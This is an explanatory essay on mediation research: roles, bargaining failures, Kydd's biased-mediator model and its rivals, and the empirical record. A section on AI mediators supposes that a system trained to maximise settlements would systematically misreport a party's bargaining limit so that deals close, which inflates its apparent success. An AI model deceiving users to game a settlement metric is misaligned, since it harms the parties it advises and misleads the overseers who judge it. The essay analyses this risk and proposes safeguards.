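# What mediation research predicts about AI systems as mediators

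## What mediators do, and why bargaining fails without them

A mediator is a third party who helps people in a dispute reach an agreement but cannot impose one. Family courts send divorcing couples to mediators, companies hire them to keep contract disputes out of court, and governments offer to mediate in other countries' wars. AI systems now do some of this work.

Mediation is most closely related to negotiation and arbitration. Mathen and Sharma (2025), in *Re-Programming Peace*, explain that negotiators deal with each other directly, while mediation brings in someone else to support the dialogue. Arbitration also brings in someone else, but the arbitrator decides the outcome. *International Mediation* (Zartman and Touval, 1985), a study of how states and international bodies mediate conflicts, distinguishes arbitration from mediation by the parties' promise in advance to accept the verdict,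 which parties to a mediation don't make.

The same distinction applies to AI products. Mondaq, a legal publisher, carries a guide to an "AI Arbitrator" that summarises a case and invites the parties to comment on the summary. Such a system should, above all, reach a correct decision. A mediator can be right about the merits and still fail, because either party may walk out. Bercovitch and Lee, two political scientists who study mediation between states, stress that the parties are free to refuse both the mediator and the outcome. Scholars disagree about whether a mediator must also be impartial. Bercovitch and Lee include impartiality in their definition, while Zartman and Touval argue that the parties care much more about whether the mediator can get them an acceptable result.

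### Three ways to mediate

Zartman and Touval sorted mediators' work into three roles, from least to most intrusive, and later researchers have mostly used their scheme or a variant of it. Suppose two flatmates have fallen out over the cleaning and no longer speak.

A facilitator keeps the parties talking and passes information between them. A friend does this by telling each side what the other is actually annoyed about and getting them both to sit down together. Zartman and Touval compare the role to a telephone wire, though they add that tact and wording matter a good deal.

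Formulation is when the mediator proposes terms or drafts the text, as the friend would by also writing a rota under which one flatmate cooks and the other cleans. People in a conflict are often too tied to their stated positions to think of a solution themselves. In the talks that ended white minority rule in Rhodesia, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, suggested an agreement that combined one demand from each side: a constitution for the white government's party and a free election for its opponents.

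The landlord could also step in, offering to pay for a cleaner for three months if the flatmates sign and threatening not to renew the lease if they don't. This is directive mediation, in which the third party uses rewards, threats or guarantees. The landlord can do it because he has leverage, the ability to change what the parties gain or lose by agreeing or refusing. Zartman and Touval called this role "manipulator", and many conflict researchers still call it "manipulation", by which they mean pressure and inducements that can be quite open. AI raises a separate worry about influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement, and it is better to keep the word "manipulation" for that.

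Researchers define these categories differently. Bercovitch and Lee limit the middle category to procedure (where the parties meet, what is on the agenda, how fast the talks go) and count substantive proposals as "directive", along with rewards and ultimatums. They report that directive strategies succeed more often, but good proposals, rather than pressure, may explain some of that success. Their figures can't separate the two effects. Anyone designing a chatbot that can suggest terms but can't make threats would need to know how much the proposals contribute on their own.

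### Why a deal that suits both sides can fail

A seller will accept 60 or more for a used bicycle, and a buyer will pay up to 80. Any price between those limits leaves both better off than no sale, and these prices make up the bargaining zone. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 80 − *p*. The two gains always add up to 20, so the price only determines how the 20 is divided, and without a sale neither gains anything. If the buyer's limit were 50, there would be no zone, and talking could not produce a sale that both preferred to no sale. A third party could still create a zone by adding more than 10 of its own money.

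People nonetheless miss deals that lie well inside the zone. One cause is private information, which one party knows and the other does not. The buyer knows that her limit is 80, but the seller thinks a limit of 120 is just as likely. Suppose he can make one final offer. Asking 80 brings him a sure gain of 20. Asking 120 brings a gain of 60 half the time, which is worth 30 on average, so he asks 120 and the buyer leaves. (Asking 120 is the better choice whenever he puts the chance of a 120 limit above one in three.) The buyer can say that 80 is her limit, but a buyer with a limit of 120 would say the same. Neither party is foolish or angry, and the sale fails because asking 120 is the seller's best policy on average.

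A mediator can address this problem through facilitation, by asking each side for its limit in a caucus (a private meeting with one party) and then telling both that a deal is possible. The mediator can also use formulation, proposing 70 without ever revealing what either side said. Both methods require the parties to tell the mediator the truth and to believe what the mediator tells them, and they may not do either.

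Suppose next that both limits are common knowledge, but the buyer has to pay on Monday for a bicycle that the seller will hand over on Friday. Once paid, the seller would do best to keep both the money and the bicycle. The buyer foresees this and refuses to pay, whether the price is 61 or 79. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want now fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. A rebel army asked to disarm first faces the same problem. Better communication or a different price doesn't solve it, but a guarantee can help, such as a third party holding the money until Friday. Providing a guarantee is part of directive mediation. Zartman and Touval found that parties sometimes accept a mediator because they expect its involvement to guarantee the agreement, and Bercovitch and Lee list offers to verify compliance among the directive tactics. A formulator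 can help a little by splitting the exchange into small steps, so that neither side can gain much by cheating at any one step.

The arithmetic also leaves out anger and misunderstanding. A buyer who felt insulted by the first price may turn down 70 out of spite. Parties may also be wrong about what they are fighting over. Mediators teach this with a story about two people who quarrel over an orange until somebody asks why they want it and learns that one needs the pulp and the other the rind. In wars the obstacle is often more basic. Zartman and Touval describe parties who dare not contact each other, or who cannot offer a concession without looking weak. In *Building Trust in Peace Mediation*, an evidence review for the US Institute of Peace, Gehrig, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) describe a deadlock in which the parties will not talk without some trust and cannot build trust without talking.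 A mediator whom both sides trust can temporarily make up for their lack of trust in each other. Facilitation is the main remedy for these problems, and formulation helps where the quarrel has hidden a trade like the one over the orange.

Real disputes mix these causes, and a mediator seldom knows at the start which ones are present. A text chatbot with no money or authority can facilitate talks and formulate proposals. This suggests it would help most when bargaining fails because of hidden limits or bad temper, and least when one side fears being cheated afterwards, unless its platform can hold a payment or enforce a promise.

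### Where the evidence comes from

Knowledge about mediation comes from four kinds of research, and they do not measure the same thing.

Political scientists have built large datasets of crises and wars. The one Bercovitch and Lee use covers 295 international conflicts up to 1995, of which 171 were mediated, in 1,583 separate attempts. Researchers coded each attempt from newspapers and news archives, and counted it as a success if it led to a ceasefire, a partial settlement or a full one. The data don't record whether the parties were satisfied. Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) used another dataset, on crises from 1918 to 2001, and judged mediation by three outcomes. The most effective style depended on the outcome. Directive mediation had the strongest effect on reaching a formal agreement and ending the crisis, while facilitation did the most to bring about a lasting reduction in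 tension.

All such datasets have a selection effect, because mediated disputes differ from unmediated ones before the mediator arrives. Exhausted parties may be more willing to accept a mediator, which would make mediation look more effective than it is. Mediators may also go where the conflict is worst, which would make it look less effective.

Case studies of peace talks show the order of events and the motives of the people in the room, which no coding scheme captures. Zartman and Touval drew on eight, including Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan in 1966 and Algerian mediation over the American hostages in Iran. But they also relied on histories of successful mediation, and successes alone don't show how often the same moves failed elsewhere.

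Court and community programmes handle many small disputes, and their evaluators can record how many cases settle, how long that takes, what the parties thought of the process and whether they kept to the agreement. An American Bar Association task force reviewed research on which mediator actions improve outcomes and which do harm. AFCC (2017), an association of family-court professionals, circulated the task force's report to its members. The disputes in court and community programmes are the closest to those a consumer chatbot would handle, although some courts order people to mediate.

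Finally, in laboratory games, volunteers bargain over stakes that researchers set. The researchers know the exact bargaining zone, can measure how much possible gain a pair misses, and can randomly assign mediators, which removes the selection effect. But the setting is artificial, because participants don't risk losing territory or a marriage. In *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) used two of these methods to study the same questions, drawing on historical crises and experiments with human subjects. In the historical record, mediated crises ended in compromise more often than unmediated ones.

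Findings about mediation in one kind of dispute do not always hold in another. Earlier research on British labour disputes had found that gentle methods were enough for disputes over pay, while matters of principle, such as whether an employer recognises a union, called for pressure from the mediator. Bercovitch and Lee's data on disputes between states do not show this pattern. On issues such as ideology, security and ethnicity, directive strategies succeeded about as often as milder ones (40.4% of attempts against 39.0%). On territory and resources, where the labour research would predict a smaller gap, directive strategies succeeded in 44.4% of attempts and milder ones in 31.8%.

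A refund dispute handled by a chatbot has less in common with a border war than a pay dispute does. States that mediate wars have aid to offer and alliances to protect, and no court has authority over the parties. A customer who wants her money back can complain to her card company or go to small-claims court, and need never deal with the shop again. The variables also change meaning, since Bercovitch and Lee score trust in the mediator as high when the mediator belongs to the same bloc as both parties, and a chatbot has no bloc. The mechanisms are much more likely to carry over to AI mediation than success rates or rankings of tactics, because a buyer with a hidden limit poses the same problem as a government with a hidden willingness to fight.

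### Where AI now acts as the third party

AI systems act as mediators in three settings. The first is a dispute between two people. *AI and Mediation* (McLaughlin, 2026), a survey of the evidence by a researcher at the Singapore International Dispute Resolution Academy, lists a Californian platform that offers an AI avatar as mediator and a service in British Columbia that helps parties settle. The second is a group discussion, where the aim is a statement that people with opposed views can endorse, and the participants often have no claims against each other. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which its developers tested with several thousand people in Britain. The third and newest setting is bargaining between AI agents. People have begun to let these agents bargain for them, and another program can mediate. In one set of experiments that McLaughlin cites, some agents revealed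 their bottom line when the other side simply asked for it.

Much of the software that mediators use does none of this. MAIA, a tool of the Singapore International Mediation Centre, writes chronologies of a case and tables of where the parties agree and differ. It also drafts settlement agreements for lawyers to revise, but it takes no part in the sessions. Evidence that AI summarises documents well supports a tool like MAIA but is little help in judging an avatar that runs the meeting. McLaughlin also found that, as of March 2026, no study had compared AI with a trained professional mediator on any task. Every study that compared AI with humans used untrained volunteers or law students.

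### What working mediators want from AI, and what they fear

Mediators mostly ask for help with paperwork. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report on a workshop that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held with the Doha Forum for more than 45 mediators and technology experts. The participants, who were concerned with armed conflict, felt the greatest pressure from the number of actors and from fragmented information. Their main worries about AI were trust, confidentiality and the risk that a system misrepresents what a party meant. Atalan and colleagues recommend tools that stay under the mediator's control, tests designed for mediation, and a narrow first pilot that simulates scenarios.

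For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professionals who handle workplace, family, business and small-claims disputes, 16 in the United States and 5 in the United Arab Emirates. They averaged 13.6 years of experience. Eight wanted help drafting agreements, which one said can take seven hours. Ten wanted support during the session, such as live notes and suggested questions, and 16 were interested in an AI co-mediator if it did not take over. Actual use seems to lag behind these wishes. Mediators whose answers appear in Santa Clara University's *Presentation on AI and Mediation* (2026) were largely positive about AI for preparation but used it less during sessions.

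The 21 disagreed about whether AI should advise the parties. Sophie, a divorce mediator, would welcome a machine that tells people how weak their case is, because she feels she cannot say so herself. Lina had seen talks stall after an AI system suggested a settlement figure and the parties fixated on it. She thinks AI could replace judges sooner than mediators, since a judge weighs evidence and a mediator has to build trust.

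Garcia Ayala and colleagues sketched three AI agents without building or testing them, and each design raised the question of whose priorities the agent should follow. A planning agent that holds mediators to an agreed strategy would correct a mediator for using slang that was winning over a wary party. A display of the possible deals would treat a lawyer's bluff as a real limit. Commercial incentives could make this worse. If the vendor charges per agreement, the agent may come to favour quick agreements, and so favour whichever party is best able to decide quickly.

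## Choosing an impartial or a partial mediator: the theory

In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade its military rulers to withdraw. As a last attempt, he sent an envoy to tell their leader, General Galtieri, in Spanish that Britain would fight if there was no settlement. Galtieri asked why the envoy was telling him this and said, wrongly, that the British wouldn't fight.

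In June 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia over its expulsion of Albanians from Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted terms only slightly better than those he had turned down before the bombing.

Kydd's influential 2003 article *Which Side Are You On?* attributes the difference to the mediators' sympathies. Haig favoured Britain, although he thought a mediator should be neutral and tried to behave like one. Anyone who wanted Argentina off the islands would have said that Britain was ready to fight, whether or not it was, so the warning gave Galtieri no reason to change his mind. Russia favoured Serbia and would have told Milosevic if it had thought NATO was bluffing, so he had reason to believe its warning.

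Haig and Chernomyrdin were both biased mediators, meaning mediators who prefer the outcome that one side wants or have closer ties to that side. More surprisingly, Kydd argues that Galtieri would have had just as little reason to believe an unbiased mediator who wanted only peace.

Two cases can illustrate this argument but not prove it. By June 1999 Milosevic had lived through weeks of bombing, while Britain had done little more than send a fleet. Kydd also cites Stigler, who argues that Russia had stopped siding with Milosevic by then and that the threat of invasion mattered little. The claim about unbiased mediators therefore rests on a mathematical model.

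### Why nobody believes a mediator who only wants peace

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that people can send without giving anything up and that bind nobody. Such messages persuade only if the sender has reason to be truthful, or at least no reason to lie. People believe a stranger who tells them the time because the stranger has no reason to lie. A government's claim that it would rather fight than give way is as hard to believe as the bicycle buyer's claim about her limit, because both have a reason to lie.

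Sending the boast through a mediator doesn't help, since each side would bluff to the mediator too. Kydd therefore assumes that the mediator has found something out independently, for example through its own intelligence service, and works out when it would pass this on honestly. (A mediator who knows only what the parties say has further problems.)

In the model, two sides dispute a territory worth 1. The occupier holds 0.6 of it but has only a 40% chance of winning a war. The occupier would also lose 0.3 by fighting, whether or not it won, so war is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 to it. War is worth 0.6 − *c* to the challenger, where *c* is what the challenger would lose by fighting. The challenger knows *c*, but the occupier knows only that *c* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.4.

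The occupier demands a share *x* and leaves the challenger 1 − *x*. The challenger fights if 0.6 − *c* is more than 1 − *x*, or equivalently if *c* is below *x* − 0.4. If the occupier insists on keeping its 0.6, challengers with costs below 0.2 will fight. These challengers are called strong and the others weak. The two kinds are equally likely, so demanding 0.6 brings a 50% risk of war. Demanding only 0.4 brings no risk. Without advice, the occupier does best by demanding 0.45 and accepting a 12.5% risk.

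The mediator has a signal about whether the challenger is weak or strong, and the signal is right 60% of the time. Suppose the mediator says "weak" and the occupier believes it. The occupier now puts the chance of a strong challenger at 40%. That 40% is spread evenly over costs from 0 to 0.2, so the risk of war at a demand of *x* is 0.4 × (*x* − 0.4)/0.2, or 2*x* − 0.8. The occupier's expected gain is

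(1.8 − 2*x*) × *x* + (2*x* − 0.8) × 0.1,

which is largest at *x* = 0.50. If the mediator says "strong", the same steps give a risk of 3*x* − 1.2 and a best demand of about 0.42. The mediator can compare what honesty and lying would lead to:

| Mediator's signal | Mediator says | Occupier demands | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | "Weak" (honest) | 0.50 | 20% |
| Weak | "Strong" (lie) | 0.42 | 3% |
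| Strong | "Strong" (honest) | 0.42 | 5% |
| Strong | "Weak" (lie) | 0.50 | 30% |

A mediator who cares only about peace says "strong" in every case, because that makes war less likely. The occupier can work this out, so it learns nothing from the advice and goes back to demanding 0.45.

After a weak signal, the mediator will be honest only if it wants something that outweighs the extra risk of war. Let *b* measure how much it values the occupier's share, and suppose war also reduces the mediator's payoff by 0.3. The mediator gets *b* × *x* from a settlement and 0.4*b* − 0.3 from a war. After a weak signal, its average payoff is 0.48*b* − 0.06 if it is honest and 0.416*b* − 0.01 if it lies, so it does better by being honest if *b* is above roughly 0.78. After a strong signal, it does better by being honest if *b* is below roughly 1.38. A mediator with a *b* of 1 wants exactly what the occupier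 wants and is well inside this range. A mediator with a *b* above 1.38, which Kydd calls "more royalist than the king", would urge the occupier to stand firm even when the occupier, knowing the same facts, would rather concede.

A mediator with better information needs less bias to be honest. If the signal is wrong only 10% of the time, Kydd's formulas give a minimum bias of about 0.17 instead of 0.78, and the overall risk of war under honest mediation drops to 5%. The minimum stays above zero as long as the signal can be wrong, because saying "weak" then always carries some risk of war, and a mediator who wants only peace will avoid saying it.

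### Whether the other side would agree, and whether it should

The occupier loses nothing by listening to an honest mediator. The choice is harder for the challenger, because this mediator is on the occupier's side. In the worked example, a weak challenger faces an average demand of 0.45 without the mediator and about 0.47 with it, so it would prefer no mediator. A strong challenger faces the same average demand either way and can still fight if the occupier makes the higher demand. But if only weak challengers refused mediation, refusing would reveal their weakness, and the occupier would demand the full 0.6.

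An early draft of *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2002) concludes that every challenger will accept the mediator if people read a refusal as a sign of weakness. If they read it as a sign of strength, this result no longer holds. The model allows either reading, and Kydd leaves it to social convention to determine which prevails. NATO had a more direct reason to accept a Russian mediator. It wanted Milosevic to believe that it would invade, and he was more likely to believe this from a friend. In *Biased Mediation*'s model of how parties select mediators, they also accept a biased one as long as the bias isn't too great.

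Honest mediation does not always make war less likely. In the worked example, the mediator reports weakness half the time and strength half the time. The risk of war is 20% after a report of weakness and 5% after a report of strength, so the average risk is 12.5%, the same as without a mediator.

The result depends on what the occupier believed beforehand. If the challenger's cost of war can be at most 0.3, an occupier without advice is worried enough to demand only 0.4, and there is no war. A mediator who sometimes reports that the challenger is weak leads the occupier to demand more, and the risk of war rises to 3.3%. If the cost can be as high as 0.7, an occupier without advice concedes nothing and runs a 28.6% risk of war, which honest mediation cuts to 21.4%.

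Kydd argues that mediators are mostly needed in disputes like this last one, where an overconfident party won't change its position. That seems a plausible guess about which disputes reach mediators, but it is still a guess. The published article omits the analysis and says simply that mediation reduces the likelihood of conflict.

### The case for moderation and reputation

Kydd's own later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), limits the argument for bias. It studies mediators who try to convince two sides that they can safely cooperate. In a single round of talks, these mediators are credible only if they care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome and aren't too averse to conflict. Mediators who favour one side fail, presumably because they would vouch for that side even if it were untrustworthy, and those who want only cooperation fail because they would vouch for anyone.

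The choice of mediator therefore depends on what the mediator must convince the parties of. An ally is the most credible mediator for telling a party that it must make concessions, and a moderate is the most credible for telling both parties that they can trust each other. In both models, a mediator who only wants an agreement is unconvincing.

Kydd found that a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias, or of indifference to the issue. Svensson's *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013) applies similar reasoning to insiders such as religious and civic leaders. They will go on dealing with the parties after the talks, so they have more to lose from being caught lying than a foreign envoy, who often goes home.

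Reputation only works if somebody can eventually find out who lied, and the 2002 draft points to a difficulty here. Suppose a mediator falsely says that the challenger is strong, so the occupier makes a low demand and the challenger accepts. Nobody learns whether the challenger would have accepted a higher demand, so the lies that a peace-seeking mediator is tempted to tell leave the least evidence.

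Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, built a model close to Kydd's and concluded that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Kydd and Rauchhaus disagree partly because they define impartiality differently. Kydd's impartial mediator doesn't care how the parties divide the territory, while Rauchhaus's prefers a division somewhere between the two settlements under discussion, so both could be right about the mediators they describe.

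They also differ over whether the mediator suffers from a war. Rauchhaus's mediators don't share the parties' losses from fighting, so a biased one may push its favourite into a confrontation, which Rauchhaus calls the "provocateur effect". The mediator in Kydd's example does the same if its own losses from war are low enough. With a bias of 1, it is honest when those losses are between about 0.22 and 0.38. Below that range it says "weak" whatever its signal, because it benefits from the occupier's gains and loses little from the war. Above the range it always says "strong". A sympathetic ally is therefore a reliable adviser only if it would also lose something if the talks failed, but not so much that it would lie to save them.

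Smith and Stam (2003) dropped the assumption that the parties are bluffing and concluded instead that biased mediators are ineffective. In their model, as Salamanca (2023) summarises it in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, the two sides fight a series of battles and sincerely disagree about who will win the next one. Many ordinary disputes look more like this than like the Falklands, for instance when two people each feel sure that a court would take their side.

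### Trusting a published rule

The mediators in Kydd's and Rauchhaus's models decide what to say after they learn the facts, which makes them hard to believe. Salamanca studied a mediator that has no stake in the outcome, announces beforehand how it will turn what it hears into a recommendation, and keeps to that rule. Knowing the rule lets the parties trust the mediator without sharing its sympathies.

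Salamanca gives a numerical example that could describe a homeowner and a builder. The builder knows whether the foundations are sound, while the homeowner knows only that one house in ten has doubtful foundations. The homeowner must decide how many inspections to order, and would want 1 if the foundations are sound and 11 if they are doubtful. The builder would want none if they are sound and 2 if they are doubtful. Without more information, the homeowner orders 2. No builder admits to a problem, because the homeowner would then order 11.

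A mediator now talks to the builder privately, under a rule that everyone has seen. If the builder reports doubtful foundations, the mediator recommends 3 inspections. If the builder reports sound foundations, the mediator recommends 1 inspection five times out of nine and 3 the rest of the time. A builder with doubtful foundations wants 2 inspections, so 1 and 3 are equally far from what he wants and he gains nothing by lying. A builder with sound foundations prefers a chance of getting only 1 inspection to the certainty of 3.

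The homeowner also has reason to follow the advice. After a recommendation of 3, the chance of doubtful foundations is 20%, up from 10%. The best number to order is the average of 1 and 11, weighted 80% and 20%, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. The rule works because it is deliberately vague, so the homeowner learns something but not enough to punish the builder for being honest.

In this model, a biased mediator is one whose rule serves one party's interests. Often the same rule is best for both parties, so bias makes no difference. Bias matters when the parties' wishes diverge much more in one situation than in the other, as they do here. Both kinds of builder are better off with the 2 inspections they would get without mediation, so a mediator working for the builder would pass on nothing. A builder could also refuse mediation and credibly explain that any builder would refuse, so the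 homeowner should infer nothing from the refusal. No rule helps once misrepresentation is too likely, which in this example means that at least one house in five has doubtful foundations.

Salamanca also questions where Kydd's mediator gets its information. He suggests that Haig probably learned of Britain's determination from the British government. That objection affects how widely Kydd's result applies, but a mediator that has formed a view is still tempted to exaggerate.

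Kydd thought that models in which the mediator follows a fixed rule described diplomacy poorly, and he objected that the mediator in them is really an "automaton". To keep the parties honest, such a rule sometimes requires the mediator to let talks fail even when it knows enough to save them, and a mediator who wants peace would not do that.

### What this predicts for AI mediators

This research is about people and governments, so applying it to AI systems is a matter of inference. The most direct prediction is about a system trained to maximise the share of disputes that settle. It is rewarded for any agreement, whatever its terms, so it has the same incentives as Kydd's peace-seeking mediator. Kydd expected his result to hold in more complicated negotiations too, because such a mediator would always choose the message with the lowest risk of breakdown, whether or not it was true. Training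 on settlements would favour the same messages, even if no one instructed the system to lie.

This could affect a user such as the bicycle seller from the previous section, who thought the buyer's limit equally likely to be 80 or 120. Suppose an AI mediator on the sales platform has evidence about the limit that is right 80% of the time. If it honestly reports a limit of 120, the seller asks 120 and loses the sale one time in five. If it reports 80, the seller asks 80 and the sale is certain. A system trained to complete sales would therefore report 80 every time.

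If sellers believed the mediator, they would always gain 20, less than the average of 30 from asking 120 with no mediator. The platform's completion rate would meanwhile rise from 50% to 100%, so the mediator would look very successful by that measure.

In Kydd's model, the parties ignore the mediator because they understand its motives, but real users may not understand them. A dealer who sells hundreds of bicycles would soon notice that the mediator always reports a low limit, while someone selling one bicycle would probably believe it. Similarly, a mediator with no preference between a company and its customers could still end up favouring the company, because the company has enough experience to ignore it.

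Developers could try to remove the incentive by making the reward the same whether or not the parties agree. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, note that an unbiased mediator who doesn't mind whether there is war or peace can credibly tell the truth. But a mediator with no stake in success also has no reason to work hard for it. A better approach may be to keep some reward for agreements and penalise false statements during training. Lies in favour of peace leave little evidence in real disputes, but in simulated ones the developer sets each party's limit and can check every claim about it.

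Deliberately biasing the system looks less practical. The range of bias that makes a mediator honest depends on the dispute. In Kydd's model, the range is about 0.92 to 1.24 when the challenger's highest possible cost of war is 0.3, and about 0.47 to 1.38 when that cost is 0.7. A developer would have to find the right amount of bias without knowing quantities such as this cost, and then explain to the other party why the mediator was biased against it.

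Software can give each party its own adviser, which a single human mediator cannot do. Kydd concedes that the mediator in his model resembles an adviser, and his reasoning suggests that people will more readily accept "you should give way here" from an assistant that works for them. This helps only if the assistants do work for the parties. If one company trains both and rewards both for settlements, each party is again getting advice from a mediator whose only goal is an agreement.

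An unbiased AI mediator should be more credible about facts that neither party knows. Kydd suggests that an unbiased expert could usefully tell both sides the likely results of an agreement. The likely result of a court case is a similar kind of fact, but a mediator trying to reach a settlement might have an incentive to tell each side privately that it would lose. Giving both sides the same written estimate would prevent that.

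Reputation could do more to keep an AI mediator honest than it does for a human one. A widely used system handles so many disputes that its honesty can be judged statistically, even when nobody can check any individual statement. In the bicycle example, an honest mediator would report the higher limit about half the time. One that reported it in only 2% of ten thousand sales would be easy to catch, provided that somebody outside the company could see the records, since the parties see only their own case.

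The same scale also makes an exposed fault more damaging. When a human mediator is caught lying, clients can turn to another. But if one model serves thousands of disputes, a single discovered fault gives everyone using it a reason to stop believing it, including people whose cases it handled honestly. Updating the model creates another problem, because people came to trust it based on the previous version's record.

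Software may have its clearest advantage in following the published rule. Kydd objected that no diplomat would behave like an automaton, but a program can. A platform could let a language model conduct the conversation and leave statements about the other party's limits to a short, fixed program that outsiders can inspect. For a bicycle sale, the program might take both parties' limits and report only whether a deal is possible. Getting the parties to report their limits truthfully would still be a problem, but they wouldn't have to guess at a mediator's motives.

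Publishing the instructions given to a language model would offer much weaker assurance, since the model may not always follow them. Even with a fixed program, the parties need to know that the platform is running the published version and that the company can't override it when a valuable deal is about to fall through, which is when it would be most tempted to.

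## What the record shows about biased mediators

In Kydd's (2003) model, a party believes a warning only from a mediator who is on its side. Several political scientists have compared biased and neutral mediators across many real disputes. Some found that biased mediators did better and others that they did worse. Much of the disagreement is about measurement, and some arises because different mediators take on different disputes.

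### Disputes between states

In 2008, Savun tested Kydd's idea on international disputes. Menninga (2024) explains in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* that Savun distinguishes absolute bias from relative bias. Absolute bias is how close the mediator is to one side, regardless of its relations with the other, while relative bias takes both relationships into account. A country that trades heavily with both sides has high absolute bias but little relative bias. Savun argues that relative bias matters more for the outcome.

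Trade was a central part of Savun's index of bias. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues report in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that Savun found mediators with close ties to be more credible and more successful. Savun also considered whether the mediator had relevant information, since a friendly mediator who knows nothing about the enemy's army has little to pass on.

Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, analysed 294 mediations by states between 1945 and 1999 and scored each mediator on its impartiality and its stake in the dispute. Impartiality helps the parties trust the mediator to be fair. A stake helps them trust it to get something done, because a state with something to gain is more willing to commit its own resources. Neither score predicted success alone, but their sum did. That could happen if mediators with a larger stake are usually less impartial,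 because the benefit of one quality would then be offset by the lack of the other.

Lee's first example is Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state who mediated between Egypt and Israel in 1975. Egypt knew the United States was Israel's ally but expected the Americans to be able to get concessions from Israel. The talks broke down in March. The United States then held back new arms deals with Israel, and the two sides signed an agreement in September.

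### Civil wars

In a civil war, the government has international recognition and usually the stronger army, while the rebels want recognition and can concentrate entirely on the fight. Svensson therefore asked which side a mediator favoured as well as whether it was biased. He studied internal conflicts from 1989 to 2003 and counted a mediator as biased if it had supported one side in the past. Mediators who favoured the government made a negotiated settlement more likely, while those who favoured the rebels had no significant effect.

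Svensson explains this as a commitment problem. A peace deal gives rebels recognition and power, and the government fears that they will exploit both. Rebels who accept a mediator friendly to the government make their promises easier to believe.

Salamanca gets the same result from his model for a different reason. If the government is like the homeowner in his example and the rebels are like the builder, a mediator working for the rebels may pass on nothing, because any disclosure would hurt them. The finding fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether a friendly mediator helps by making promises credible or by passing on information.

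Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, then looked at the contents of 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. He expected neutral mediators, who mainly want the war to end, to hurry the parties into a lower-quality deal. He expected biased mediators to take more care, because they want terms that protect their own side. As he expected, biased mediation more often produced power sharing, security guarantees from outsiders and provisions on justice.

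The terms also depended on whom the mediator favoured. Compared with neutral mediators, mediators who favoured the rebels brought more political power sharing and more outside security guarantees. Those who favoured the government brought more regional power sharing and more amnesties for the government's own people. Svensson points out that amnesties make peace agreements easier to sign but let human-rights abusers go free.

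Svensson calls agreements with such provisions better because earlier research had linked the provisions to lasting peace. He is judging the text, however, and an agreement can promise power sharing that never happens. He also classed a mediation as biased if any of the mediators was biased, so a neutral co-mediator may be partly responsible for the better agreements.

Menninga found that almost half of the mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator. Earlier researchers had mostly thought that having several mediators made success less likely, because the mediators send conflicting messages and the parties look for the one they like best. In Burundi, mediators who failed to coordinate undermined the peace process. In Angola, however, the United States, Russia and Portugal worked with the United Nations to broker an agreement.

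Menninga's explanation is that a team of mediators can be balanced, with one friendly to the government and another friendly to the rebels. Each side then has a mediator it believes and some protection if the other side breaks its promises. Balance made an agreement more likely only in small teams. It also affected whether the agreement stopped the violence, but not in the way Menninga had expected.

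*Leanings and Dealings*, a study of international organisations' mediation in civil wars from 1975 to 2004, reports a similar result. Organisations whose members supported both sides did better than organisations whose members had taken no interest. In both studies, the successful mediators had ties to both sides rather than to neither.

### How a helpful mediator can look harmful

The selection effect makes comparisons like these risky. Suppose a mediator raises the chance of settlement from 80% to 90% in easy disputes and from 20% to 40% in hard ones. Suppose also that there are 100 disputes of each kind, and that the parties mostly call the mediator when they are desperate.

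| | Easy disputes settled | Hard disputes settled | All disputes settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mediator | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |
| With the mediator | 9 of 10 (90%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

A researcher who sees only the last column would conclude that the mediator lowers the settlement rate by 29 percentage points. If both groups had contained equal numbers of easy and hard disputes, the rates would have been 50% without the mediator and 65% with it.

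Gartner and Premack (2014) argue that regional organisations suffer from this effect in civil wars. Because their member states neighbour the country at war, these organisations are inherently biased, and both governments and rebels prefer to avoid them. The parties turn to them only when the war is costly, victory is unlikely and few alternatives remain, which makes it hard to see from the organisations' results what they do well.

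Mediators can also seem more effective than they are if they take easier conflicts. Svensson found that insiders, such as religious leaders from the country itself, made a settlement more likely but tended to take the easiest conflicts. Svensson also says, in a report on his research, that parties to civil wars accept mediation only in the most costly conflicts, which isn't true of disputes between states.

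Researchers can partly correct for this by using a single model to estimate both who mediates and who succeeds. Crescenzi and colleagues did so for disputes over territory, rivers and maritime areas in the Western Hemisphere from 1816 to 2001. For every year of every dispute, they listed the states that could have mediated, which gave 168,031 opportunities. States took up 276 of these, and 133 of the attempts led to an agreement.

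The study measured closeness by trade and by how similar two countries' alliances were. States closer to the target, the country defending the existing arrangement, were more likely to mediate. Those that traded most with the target were about 25 times as likely to mediate as those that traded least, and those with the most similar alliances were about 3.5 times as likely as those with the least similar. Closeness to the challenger had no significant effect.

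When the researchers analysed success separately, trade with the target also seemed to make successful mediation much more likely. But in the combined model, almost every factor affected only whether a state mediated. Crescenzi and colleagues conclude that states foresee where mediation will work and offer it there. Ties to one side might then lead a state to mediate disputes that are likely to be resolved, without making it better at resolving them.

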